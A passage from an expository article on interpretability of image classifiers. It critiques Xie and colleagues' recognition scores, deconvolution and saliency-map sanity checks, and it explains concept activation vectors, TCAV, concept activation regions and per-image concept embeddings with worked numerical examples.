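When the score is 0.284, adding a map raises it if more than about 22% of the pixels the map adds lie on the concept. The algorithm keeps the map only if the score rises by more than 0.01.

Xie and colleagues did not report how many maps the algorithm usually chose. The stopping rule requires each map to add more than 0.01 to the score, so a score of 0.284 can involve at most 28 maps and a score of 0.802 at most 80. The algorithm could have chosen anywhere from one map to nearly a third of the layer.

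### Scores for 370 concepts

The network was an AlexNet trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. Xie and colleagues trained it further on ADE20K, a dataset of images in which people have outlined and named the objects. ADE20K has over 1,000 kinds of scene, but most have few photographs, so they used only the 16 with at least 99. These include bedrooms, kitchens, streets, skyscrapers and airport terminals. The network trained on 60% of the images for 30 passes through the data and correctly classified 74.9% of the rest. The classes range from 99 images of game rooms to 2,038 of streets, and a classifier that always answered "street" would have been right about 27% of the time.

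They then drew 50 images at random from each class, 800 in total, which contained 370 different concepts. Only about 40 game-room images were set aside for testing, so at least ten of the 50 drawn from that class must have come from the training set.

Across all concepts in the sampled images, the mean recognition score was 0.315 and the median 0.284. The middle half of the scores lay between 0.174 and 0.429. A region with the same area as the mask would cover about 44% of it at a score of 0.284, and about 89% at 0.8.

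In one bedroom photograph with eight annotated concepts, the bed scored highest, at 0.802. Its summed deconvolution showed the bed's texture and the shape of the frame, and covered few pixels elsewhere. The chair scored 0.287, close to the median. Its chosen maps covered most of the chair, including the legs and back, but also straight lines and textures on the surrounding wall and floor. The stairs scored lowest, at 0.225, because their maps missed part of them and extended onto the wall and a door.

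### What a typical score is worth

A recognition score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the concept fills. Maps that were active across the whole image would get a score equal to the concept's share of it. For a wall or a bed that fills 28% of the image, they would score 0.28, almost exactly the median, without being selective. For a lamp that fills 1% of the image, a score of 0.28 would be 28 times what full coverage gives, and much better evidence that the maps respond to the lamp.

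Xie and colleagues gave no such baseline, so the median can't show that the network represents a typical concept. The bed's score is more convincing, because covering the whole photograph would produce it only if the bed filled 80% of the image, which is unlikely with seven other annotated concepts.

A result from a different task shows how well an uninformative region can score. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi outlined the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. One of their baselines used no neural network. It started with the same fixed blob for every image and passed it to GrabCut, a program that adjusts a rough region to the colours in the picture. This baseline reached a mean IoU of 0.463, higher than three quarters of the scores in Xie and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object near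 the middle and GrabCut improved the outlines.

The algorithm also raises the score by selecting the maps with the same annotation mask it then grades them against. With 256 maps to choose from, some will fit by luck. If a concept filled three pixels of a ten-pixel image and each of the 256 maps covered three pixels at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least one map matched the concept exactly. An exact match by luck is virtually impossible in a real photograph, but a partial match is still much more likely among 256 maps than in a single map chosen beforehand.

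The algorithm also selects maps separately for each image. Maps 12, 80 and 201 might cover the bed in one bedroom, and a completely different set might cover it in the next. Both beds could score well even if no set of maps responded reliably to beds. Net2Vec avoids this problem by learning one set of weights per concept and testing it on held-out images.

A high score that passed these checks still wouldn't show that the network recognises a concept as Xie and colleagues define it. Their definition requires some set of positions in the late feature maps to activate only because the concept is present, and overlap can't establish that cause. For example, a map that responds to thin vertical lines will cover the legs of a chair, so the algorithm may choose it for "chair", but the map would respond the same way to a ladder in the chair's place. The lines on the wall and floor in the bedroom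 photograph suggest that something like this happened with the chair there.

### What deconvolution recovers

These doubts apply to any method of turning a feature map into a region. Deconvolution has the further problem that its pictures may show the structure of the photograph more than what the feature map responds to.

Deconvolution is nearly the same calculation as the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two differ only at the ReLU. The gradient passes a value down if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvolution passes down any positive value, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both conditions. The table shows what each method passes down in the four cases.

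| Unit's input in the forward pass | Value arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient maps are noisy, but this small change lets the other two methods produce recognisable edges and textures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that these pictures are clearer because the methods partly copy the input image, which has little to do with the network's decision.

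Their argument starts from a network with random filters. A patch of the image can be drawn as an arrow that points right, and eight filters as arrows of length 1 in the eight compass directions. Only the filters that point right, up-right and down-right respond to the patch, because their dot product with it is positive. Their average is an arrow of length about 0.8 that also points right. The random filters that respond to a patch therefore average out to a copy of it. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters, with positive weights, at every patch. With enough filters, the result is the original image, whichever class score the calculation starts from. The gradient also has negative weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise.

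Deconvolution averages all eight arrows regardless of which filters responded, which gives zero, so in a simple random network it also produces noise. With max pooling, however, a pooling window usually selects a position where the filter responded, and the switches carry this information back down. Deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation and recovers the image, though never perfectly. AlexNet has two max-pooling layers below its last convolutional layer, so the argument applies to the kind of network that Xie and colleagues used.

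Nie and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a three-layer network with random weights. Deconvolution turned a cat photograph into noise unless the network used max pooling, which made the cat recognisable. They also tested VGG-16, a deeper image classifier, with random weights, and both deconvolution and guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

In the trained VGG-16, the recovery was only partial because trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than those of the other two methods. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but the other two maps hardly at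 all.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found something similar in AlexNet two years earlier, using a test closer to what Xie and colleagues did. They kept the photograph and the switches fixed and changed only where the deconvolution started, using the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random mixture of all of them. The output image barely changed when they started from the pooling layer directly after the last convolution, and it changed even less when they started from the class scores. They concluded that the output depends mainly on information recorded in the forward pass, such as the switches, and only weakly on the chosen neuron.

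They also used deconvolution to outline objects, starting from the highest class score. With GrabCut, deconvolution reached a mean IoU of 0.483, barely above the fixed blob's 0.463 and below the gradient's 0.571. It labelled 75.9% of pixels correctly, fewer than the blob's 79.0%.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two simple tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the parameter test, they replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the map each time. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. In the data test, they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so its maps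 should differ from the original network's.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. After the label shuffle, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

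Some other methods gave mixed results. In maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, randomising the weights scrambled the signs but left the outline of a bird visible. A score based on overlap could therefore stay much the same even though the map no longer reflected the trained weights, because a region that ignores signs would keep much of its shape.

Adebayo and colleagues cited Nie and colleagues' analysis of deconvolution but did not test the method, so their experiments are evidence against it only insofar as it resembles guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the parameter test on deconvolution and other methods, and deconvolution failed. They also found a bug in the earlier code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, guided backpropagation still failed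 for the later layers.

Other methods fail because their maps hardly depend on the class being explained. One variant of LRP passes down only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix without negative entries at each layer. After enough layers, the results for different classes point in almost the same direction. For example, a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one multiplication, and into (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues got nearly identical maps for the two animals. The basic LRP rule also passes down negative contributions and doesn't have this problem.

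Later work broadly supports the division between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, but cautions about the choice of random weights. Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a different type of network.

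### How far the criticism reaches

Three of the four critical studies tested deconvolution directly, but most of their tests started from a class score, while Xie and colleagues started from feature maps in the last convolutional layer.

| Study | Tested deconvolution | Networks | Start of the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Yes | AlexNet, VGG-16 | Neurons after the last convolution, and class scores |
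| Nie and colleagues | Yes | Random three-layer network, VGG-16 | Class scores |
| Adebayo and colleagues | No | Inception v3 and small networks | Class scores |
| Sixt and colleagues | Yes | VGG-16, ResNet-50, a small network | Class scores |

These criticisms apply only partly to Xie and colleagues, because their deconvolution starts in the last convolutional layer. It never passes through the fully connected layers, so the finding that randomising those layers leaves the map unchanged doesn't count against it. Part of Nie and colleagues' explanation for trained networks also depends on a fully connected layer, where the maps for different neurons were almost the same. Xie and colleagues also used deconvolution to find where in the photograph a feature map's input came from, rather than to explain a class, and a method can do that without distinguishing between classes.

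Mahendran and Vedaldi's result weakens this defence because it includes neurons directly after the last convolution. However, they compared neurons at the same place in the image, and two feature maps are usually active in different places, so a deconvolution can still show roughly where a map was active. Their evidence on this point also consists only of example pictures, with no measure of how much the output changed.

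Deconvolution most likely shows the rough location reliably, but the detail much less so. This would tend to inflate the recognition score, because an annotation mask follows the outline of an object, and so do the strongest edges in a photograph. If deconvolution copies those edges wherever a map is active, the region may fit the bed even if the map responds to blankets or to anything else in that part of the room. The bed frame in the 0.802 result could have come from the photograph in this way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the relatively high resolution of such heat maps as their main strength, but fine detail is helpful only if it comes from the feature map.

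### Controls that could settle it

A few more measurements would show how much of a recognition score reflects the network. The easiest to add is the score for full coverage, reported next to each result. A score of 0.287 for a chair that fills 5% of the photograph is a very different finding from the same score for a wall that fills 30%.

One could select a set of maps for "bed" on half of the bedroom photographs and score the same set on the other half, so that the maps aren't chosen using the masks they are scored against. If the score fell from 0.8 to near the score for covering the whole image, the maps had fitted individual photographs and did not represent beds in general. One could also repeat the original search with each mask moved to a different part of the image. The maps can't represent a bed-shaped piece of wall, so any score they reach in this test comes from the search and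 the size of the mask.

For deconvolution, the most direct control is to randomise the five convolutional layers and repeat the whole procedure with the same photographs and masks. A random network has learned nothing about beds, so if it scored almost as well as the trained one, the score would mostly reflect the search, the architecture and the edges in the photograph. The comparison should use several random networks, since any one may be unusual.

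One could also easily adapt Mahendran and Vedaldi's test by moving the activations of the chosen maps to the same positions in other, randomly selected maps, keeping the pooling switches, and deconvolving again. If the region stayed the same, its shape would depend on where the maps were active, not on which maps they were. Stretching the activations to the size of the photograph, as Network Dissection does, would avoid deconvolution but give a coarser outline.

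None of these controls shows that the bed causes the maps to respond. Testing that requires changing the photograph. If covering the bed stops the chosen maps from responding, and covering an equally large piece of wall does not, something about the bed causes the response. Replacing the bed with a sofa covered in the same blanket would then help to separate the effect of the bed from that of its texture. Xie and colleagues left occlusion to future work, and planned to use it to study how rare concepts affect the network's classification.

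## Concepts as vectors over feature maps

A concept vector gives each feature map a fixed weight, so the same vector can be applied to different images. Xie and colleagues instead chose a new set of feature maps for every photograph, so their result for one bedroom can't be applied to the next. A concept vector's weights form a direction in activation space, and the further an image's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly they should encode the concept. Net2Vec's learned weights are one such vector. Other methods obtain the weights differently, and one also tests whether the direction affects the class score.

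### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the **concept activation vector** (CAV). To get one for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. It classifies a photograph as striped if a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant is positive.

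The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weights form an arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. This arrow, the boundary's normal, is the concept activation vector. The method needs no annotation masks. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

Kim and colleagues' classifier has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, which would be 43,264 weights in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Averaging each map over its positions first would leave 256, one per map. Without averaging, a linear classifier has so many weights and so few training images that it can separate almost any two sets of images, even random ones. Accuracy on the training images is therefore uninformative, so they measured it on held-out images. Colours were easy to separate throughout the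 network, while people and objects became easier to separate in later layers.

The second method, the **difference of means**, needs no classifier. It subtracts the average activations over images without the concept from the average over images with it. If a layer has two feature maps, and their averages are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the concept vector is (2, 0). A new image with activations (4, 5) scores 2 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 8, while the average image scores 6 with the concept and 2 without it. The second map's activation of 5 doesn't affect the score because that map is equally active, on average, in both sets. Visual-TCAV, which draws heat maps for concepts, uses this kind of vector.

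The third method fits a new vector to each image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, stretch the feature maps and the annotation mask to 100 × 100 pixels and look for the weights that best rebuild the mask from the maps. They call the result a **local concept embedding** (LoCE). They calculate the prediction $P_{ij}$ for each pixel as in Net2Vec, but apply the weights to the full activations instead of thresholded ones. The fit should make the following measure of agreement as large as possible, where $m_{ij}$ is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is the number of pixels:

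$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\alpha\, P_{ij}\, m_{ij} + (1-\alpha)(1-P_{ij})(1-m_{ij})\Big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the image outside the mask. If a bed fills 20% of the image, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and each bed pixel counts four times as much as any other pixel. This keeps the fit from doing well by labelling everything as background. (The paper prints the expression as a loss to minimise, but since it grows with agreement, a minus sign seems to be missing.)

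### The TCAV score

A concept vector by itself is evidence only of presence. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), also from Kim and colleagues, brings in the class score. It starts with the conceptual sensitivity of an image $x$, which is the rate at which the class score $y_c$ rises when the activations move a very small step along the concept vector $v$:

$$S_c(x) = \nabla_A\, y_c(x) \cdot v$$

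If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.5, −0.2) and the vector is (2, 0), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1, so a step towards the concept raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_c = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_c(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of images that belong to class $c$. The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. If four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −4, the TCAV score is 0.75, although the average sensitivity is −0.9. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret for a whole class, and they note that one could also use the sizes. Counting signs also makes the score independent of the concept vector's length, and a single image with an extreme gradient can't dominate it. The drawback is that a score of 1 can come from a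 strong effect in every image or from a negligible one.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. "Red" was important for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, as expected. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to label gender.

Another test of TCAV used a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 had a relatively high TCAV score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this result but doesn't prove that the aneurysms caused the errors. Like all gradient methods, TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step, which can differ from the effect of removing the concept.

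### Random vectors as a control

Two sets of random photographs also produce a vector with a TCAV score. This score is 0.5 on average, because both orders of the two sets are equally likely and swapping them reverses the vector. The reversal flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2.

A single random vector can still score far from 0.5. If the network after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so a vector's sensitivities all have the same sign and its score is either 0 or 1. About half of all random vectors then score 1, so one high score is weak evidence.

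Kim and colleagues train the concept's classifier many times, typically 500, with different random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

Passing the test doesn't mean much on its own, because 500 runs can make a very small difference significant. If the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-value is 0.02 / (0.1/√500), or about 4.5, which is highly significant even though 0.52 is practically the same as chance. All the runs also use the same concept images, so the test can't detect whether they were badly chosen.

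### Overlap, separability and alignment

Researchers judge concept vectors by at least three standards. Overlap is the IoU between the region a vector marks in an image and the annotation mask. Separability is how well the vector distinguishes images with the concept from those without it. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the direction in which the activations move when the concept is added to an image. Measuring alignment requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept.

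A made-up example shows how these can differ. One feature map responds to beds and to bright light, and a second responds only to bright light. Two photographs without a bed, one dark and one bright, have average activations of (1, 1) and (3, 3). Adding a bed to each gives (2, 1) and (4, 3), so the true direction of "bed" is (1, 0). The class score for "bedroom" is the first activation plus twice the second.

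| Concept vector | Alignment | Separability (AUC) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear classifier, (1, −1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

The difference of means points in the right direction, but it gives the dark room with a bed a lower score (2) than the bright room without one (3). The classifier avoids this mistake by subtracting the second map, which cancels the effect of the light. But a step along its vector also lowers the second map, as darkening the room would, and this lowers the "bedroom" score. The vector's TCAV score is therefore 0, which suggests that beds lower the "bedroom" score, although adding a bed raises it by 1.

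Overlap can be zero even when separability is perfect. Suppose the bed's extra activation in the first map falls on the wall above the headboard, and light affects both maps equally at every position. The image averages don't change, so the table stays the same. But the classifier's vector now marks only the wall, so its IoU with the "bed" mask is 0.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same conflict between alignment and separability in real networks. They call anything unrelated to the concept, such as the light in the example, a distractor. A classifier gives weight to distractors whenever this helps it to separate the images. Their alternative, the **pattern-based vector**, reverses the calculation and predicts each activation from the concept label $t$:

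$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

With yes-or-no labels, this is simply the difference of means.

To know the true directions, they used datasets in which they controlled the concepts. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset and brightened some of the X-rays in a dataset of children's hands. They also used artificial pictures of birds in which a single body part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors aligned better with the true direction, while the classifier vectors separated the images better.

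The bird networks had to use the class-defining part, so the part's TCAV score should be close to 1. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, all the vectors did equally well. However, Pahde and colleagues report only the distance from 0.5, so a vector that pointed the wrong way for every image, scoring 0, would get the same result as one that scored 1.

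They also used the vectors to make networks unlearn the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along the vector during further training. In VGG16, the share of relevance that LRP assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 54% with the best classifier vector. In the other two networks, the choice of vector changed this share by no more than three percentage points.

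The better vector depends on its use. A TCAV score needs a vector with the right direction, so the difference of means suits it better. Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier vector may be better for deciding whether an image contains the concept.

### How much the example images matter

A different set of random images gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a TCAV score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would lead to different conclusions. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments with 10 to 300 random images confirmed this for several networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, and the result also held for text and tables.

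By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, because some images have sensitivities close to zero. Suppose the vector for "striped" should be (1, 0). The gradient of the zebra score is (1, 0) for 60 of 100 zebra photographs and (0, 1) for the other 40, so those 40 have no sensitivity to stripes and the correct TCAV score is 0.6.

An estimated vector always has some error. If the estimate is (1, 0.001), all 40 sensitivities become slightly positive and the score jumps to 1, while if it is (1, −0.001), the score stays at 0.6. Using more random images makes the error smaller, but its sign still depends on chance.

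Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, as Kim and colleagues do. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. In the example, the average would settle near 0.8, which is still too high because half of the indifferent images count as sensitive. These images would hardly affect a measure that used the sizes of the sensitivities. For a stable vector rather than a stable score, they recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible. This method was the most stable for a given computing time.

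They also found that the different methods give very similar vectors. This seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wenkmann and Garreau compared the vectors with each other and had no true direction to check them against, while Pahde and colleagues planted concepts with a known direction. Training settings may also explain some of the disagreement. A strong penalty on large weights pushes a logistic classifier's vector towards the difference of means, so these two vectors can be nearly the same in one study and diverge in another.

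More random photographs can't make up for unsuitable concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept could point in quite different directions when learned from different datasets. Vectors for the same concept can also differ between layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), derived conditions under which a concept's vectors in two layers are inconsistent, which helps to explain why TCAV can give conflicting results for different layers of the same network.

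### Concepts and their usual surroundings

If every photograph of a bed also shows curtains, no method can determine from these images alone which activations belong to the bed. Suppose beds add (2, 0) to the average activations and curtains add (0, 1). The difference of means between these photographs and random ones without curtains is then (2, 1), which mixes the two concepts. The pattern-based vector has the same problem, because it ignores distractors only if they are equally common with and without the concept.

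Kim and colleagues found such a mixture when they ranked pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO". The top three pictures all showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties in photographs. The researchers suggested using such rankings to reveal biases in the example images.

A better comparison set can remove some of the mixture. If the images without a bed also show curtains, the difference in the example goes back to (2, 0). Kim and colleagues used a similar approach for relative concept vectors, training the classifier for "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs, so that features shared by all the textures no longer help to separate them. This works only if the surroundings also occur without the concept. A classifier for "pillow" can be trained against photographs of beds without pillows, which are easy to find, but hardly any photographs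 show a bed without a mattress.

*Explaining Explainability* describes a related problem: a vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. The classifier in Kim and colleagues' method has separate weights for each position. If all the example beds are in the lower half of the image, the classifier may learn large weights there and miss a bunk bed near the top. Averaging each feature map over its positions removes these separate weights but also discards information about where the concept is.

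### Concepts without a single direction

Concept vectors assume that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, since the network was not trained to separate concepts. In their example, a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows needs the four classes to be linearly separable at its final layer, but tigers and zebras together need not be linearly separable from lions and cows.

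For instance, a layer with two feature maps might place zebras at (3, 3), tigers at (1, 1), lions at (3, 1) and cows at (1, 3). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Striped and plain animals both average (2, 2), so the difference of means is (0, 0) and there is no concept vector, even though the network places striped and plain animals at different points.

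A **concept activation region** is the part of activation space where images with the concept predominate, and it may consist of several separate clusters. To find it, Crabbé and van der Schaar define a concept density at each point $h$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^+_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^-_n)$$

The $h^+_n$ are the activations of the $N$ images with the concept, and the $h^-_n$ are those of $N$ images without it. The kernel $\kappa$ measures how close two points are, for example as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. With one image per animal, the density is about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at the zebra's position and −0.48 at the lion's. In practice, the method uses a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which doesn't need to compare each new image with all the examples.

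The region solves the problem of separability, but it replaces the TCAV score with TCAR, the share of a class's images whose activations lie in the concept's region. TCAR doesn't use the gradient of the class score, so all zebra images could lie in the region for "striped" and give a score of 1 even if stripes had no effect on the zebra score. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores agree better with human annotations than TCAV scores do. This is good evidence that TCAR measures whether a concept is present, but human annotations can't show what a network relies on.

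### One vector per image

Mikriukov and colleagues studied how a concept's vectors vary from image to image. They fitted separate vectors for 3,212 annotation masks of 19 concepts, including people, vehicles and animals, from the MS COCO dataset. They did this in three convolutional networks (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and the object detector YOLOv5) and three transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

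In a preliminary test on 950 of the masks, the vectors reached a mean IoU of 0.63 to 0.69 in the tested layers of MobileNetV3 and 0.55 to 0.67 in those of EfficientNet. These scores were measured on the same masks the vectors were fitted to. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a weighted sum is too simple to overfit a single image, but this isn't obvious, because AlexNet's last convolutional layer would have 256 weights to fit 169 positions per image, enough to reproduce almost any pattern at that resolution.

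Comparing the vectors across images gives more convincing evidence that they encode concepts. Somewhat more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept, so most shared the same one. Similar photographs may produce similar vectors for other reasons, though, so it would help to know the result for masks moved to an arbitrary part of the image.

The vectors for one concept often formed several groups. In two object detectors, YOLOv5 and the transformer DETR, the vectors for cars split into near, mid-distance and distant groups. In the four image classifiers, only the near and mid-distance groups appeared. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers were trained mostly on photographs of single objects and their late layers are too coarse for distant cars. The researchers set the thresholds for these groups by hand, so the number of groups is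 partly their choice.

Vectors for different concepts also overlapped, especially those for cars, trucks and buses. This was partly because some annotators had marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, and the label "truck" covered vans, pickups and lorries. To measure the overlap, the researchers sorted the vectors into clusters without using the labels and computed the purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. In the last tested layer, purity was only 0.30 for MobileNetV3 and 0.47 for EfficientNet. Concept activation regions wouldn't solve this problem, because they also require a boundary between images with and without the concept.

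Some of the variation comes from the background. A vector fitted to one image only has to distinguish the concept from what else is in that image. For a cat on a sofa, weights for fur may be enough, but if a dog is lying next to the cat, the vector also needs weights for a feature that dogs lack. A search with the vector of a cat next to a monitor found other cats next to monitors. Two different vectors for "cat" therefore don't prove that the network has two representations of cats.

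Small changes to the image also affect the vectors. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range left a correlation of at least 0.95 between the old and new vectors in the last tested layers of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet. At 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.6, although the mask was unchanged.

A single vector for the whole concept loses these differences. If near cars had the vector (1, −1) and distant cars (−1, 1), the average would be (0, 0), which marks nothing. The real averages lost some information, though not this much. The mean of all the vectors for a concept outlined it less well than Net2Vec's learned weights, and about as well as Net2Vec limited to 16 filters. Separate means for each group did as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, but this comparison used the best-matching group mean, an advantage a single vector doesn't have.

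Training several global vectors on random subsets wouldn't recover the rare groups. Suppose 10 of 100 car images show distant cars. In a random sample of 10 images, the chance that at least 7 show distant cars is less than one in a million. Nearly every vector learned from a random sample of this size would therefore mainly describe the more common cars.

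## Whether recognising concepts goes with correct decisions

A good outline of a bed, from either a greedy selection of maps or a concept vector, is evidence that a network represents beds. Xie and colleagues also asked whether such representations go with correct decisions. They averaged the recognition scores from their 800 photographs within each of the 16 scene classes, then compared each average with the network's accuracy on that class.

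### Recognition and accuracy in 16 scenes

Pearson's correlation between average recognition and accuracy was only 0.187, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Squaring 0.187 gives 0.035, so differences in recognition account for about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

Some individual classes fitted the expected pattern much better. Skyscrapers and snowy mountains did best on both measures. Xie and colleagues report average scores of 0.532 for sky, 0.407 for skyscraper and 0.362 for building in the skyscraper photographs, and 0.562 for mountain in the snowy mountain photographs. One would expect these concepts to identify the scenes.

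Concepts in the airport terminal photographs also had high recognition scores, but the network classified these photographs poorly. Floors scored 0.585 and ceilings 0.559, both higher than any of the three concepts in the skyscraper photographs. Both appeared in at least 45 of the 50 terminal images, but offices and corridors also have floors and ceilings. Xie and colleagues considered armchairs (0.555) and shops (0.548) better signs of a terminal, although these appeared in only one of the sampled images. Shops are a plausible clue, but armchairs would more naturally suggest a living room.

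### Sparse concepts

The armchair in the airport terminal is a **sparse concept**, Xie and colleagues' term for one that appears in few of a class's images. A network may recognise such a concept and still have too few training examples to connect it with the class. In every class, most concepts appeared in fewer than 10 of the 50 images. Bedrooms, hotel rooms and dining rooms, which vary more in appearance, had more sparse concepts than skyscrapers, snowy mountains and streets, which look fairly uniform.

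Some sparse concepts still had high recognition scores. Xie and colleagues suggest that the network may learn them from other scenes. For example, chairs may be rare in photographs of one kind of room but appear in many other kinds of room.

They hypothesised that the network does better on a class with few sparse concepts and many common, well-recognised ones. To test this, they drew a scatter plot for each class, with each concept's average recognition score on the horizontal axis and the number of images it appeared in on the vertical axis. They fitted a straight line to each plot and found a correlation of 0.444 between the slopes and the network's accuracy on the classes.

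The slope is an indirect measure of what the hypothesis describes. Suppose a class has two concepts, one with a score of 0.2 that appears in 5 images and one with a score of 0.7 that appears in 25. The slope is 20/0.5 = 40. Suppose another class has one concept with a score of 0.3 that appears in 9 images and one with a score of 0.2 that appears in 5. Its slope is 4/0.1, which is also 40. The two classes get the same result in this test, even though the second has no common or well-recognised concepts.

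### Unique and misleading concepts

Common concepts can also differ in how much they reveal about a scene. Sand and shells suggest a beach, whereas a wall could belong to almost any room. Xie and colleagues measured this with a **uniqueness score**:

$$U(c) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of scene classes in which } c \text{ appears}}{\text{number of scene classes}}$$

Walls appeared in 15 of the 16 classes, so their uniqueness is 1 − 15/16, or 0.063. Floors appeared in 12 classes and scored 0.25, while doors, windows and ceilings appeared in 11 and scored 0.3125. A concept that appears in only one class gets the highest possible score, 0.9375. Of the 370 concepts, 210 had this score, but many of them were probably sparse.

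To filter out sparse concepts, Xie and colleagues used a **popularity score**, which they calculated separately for each class:

$$P(c) = \frac{\text{number of sampled images of the class that contain } c}{\text{number of sampled images of the class}}$$

An armchair that appears in one of 50 airport terminals has a popularity of 0.02 there, and a ceiling that appears in 45 of them has a popularity of 0.9.

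Two thresholds then divide the concepts. Those with a popularity of at most $\beta$ drop out. The remaining ones count as "unique" if their uniqueness is above $\alpha$ and as "misleading" otherwise. For each class, Xie and colleagues averaged the recognition scores of the two groups separately and combined them:

$$S_{\text{syn}} = \frac{S_{\text{unique}} + 1 - S_{\text{mislead}}}{2}$$

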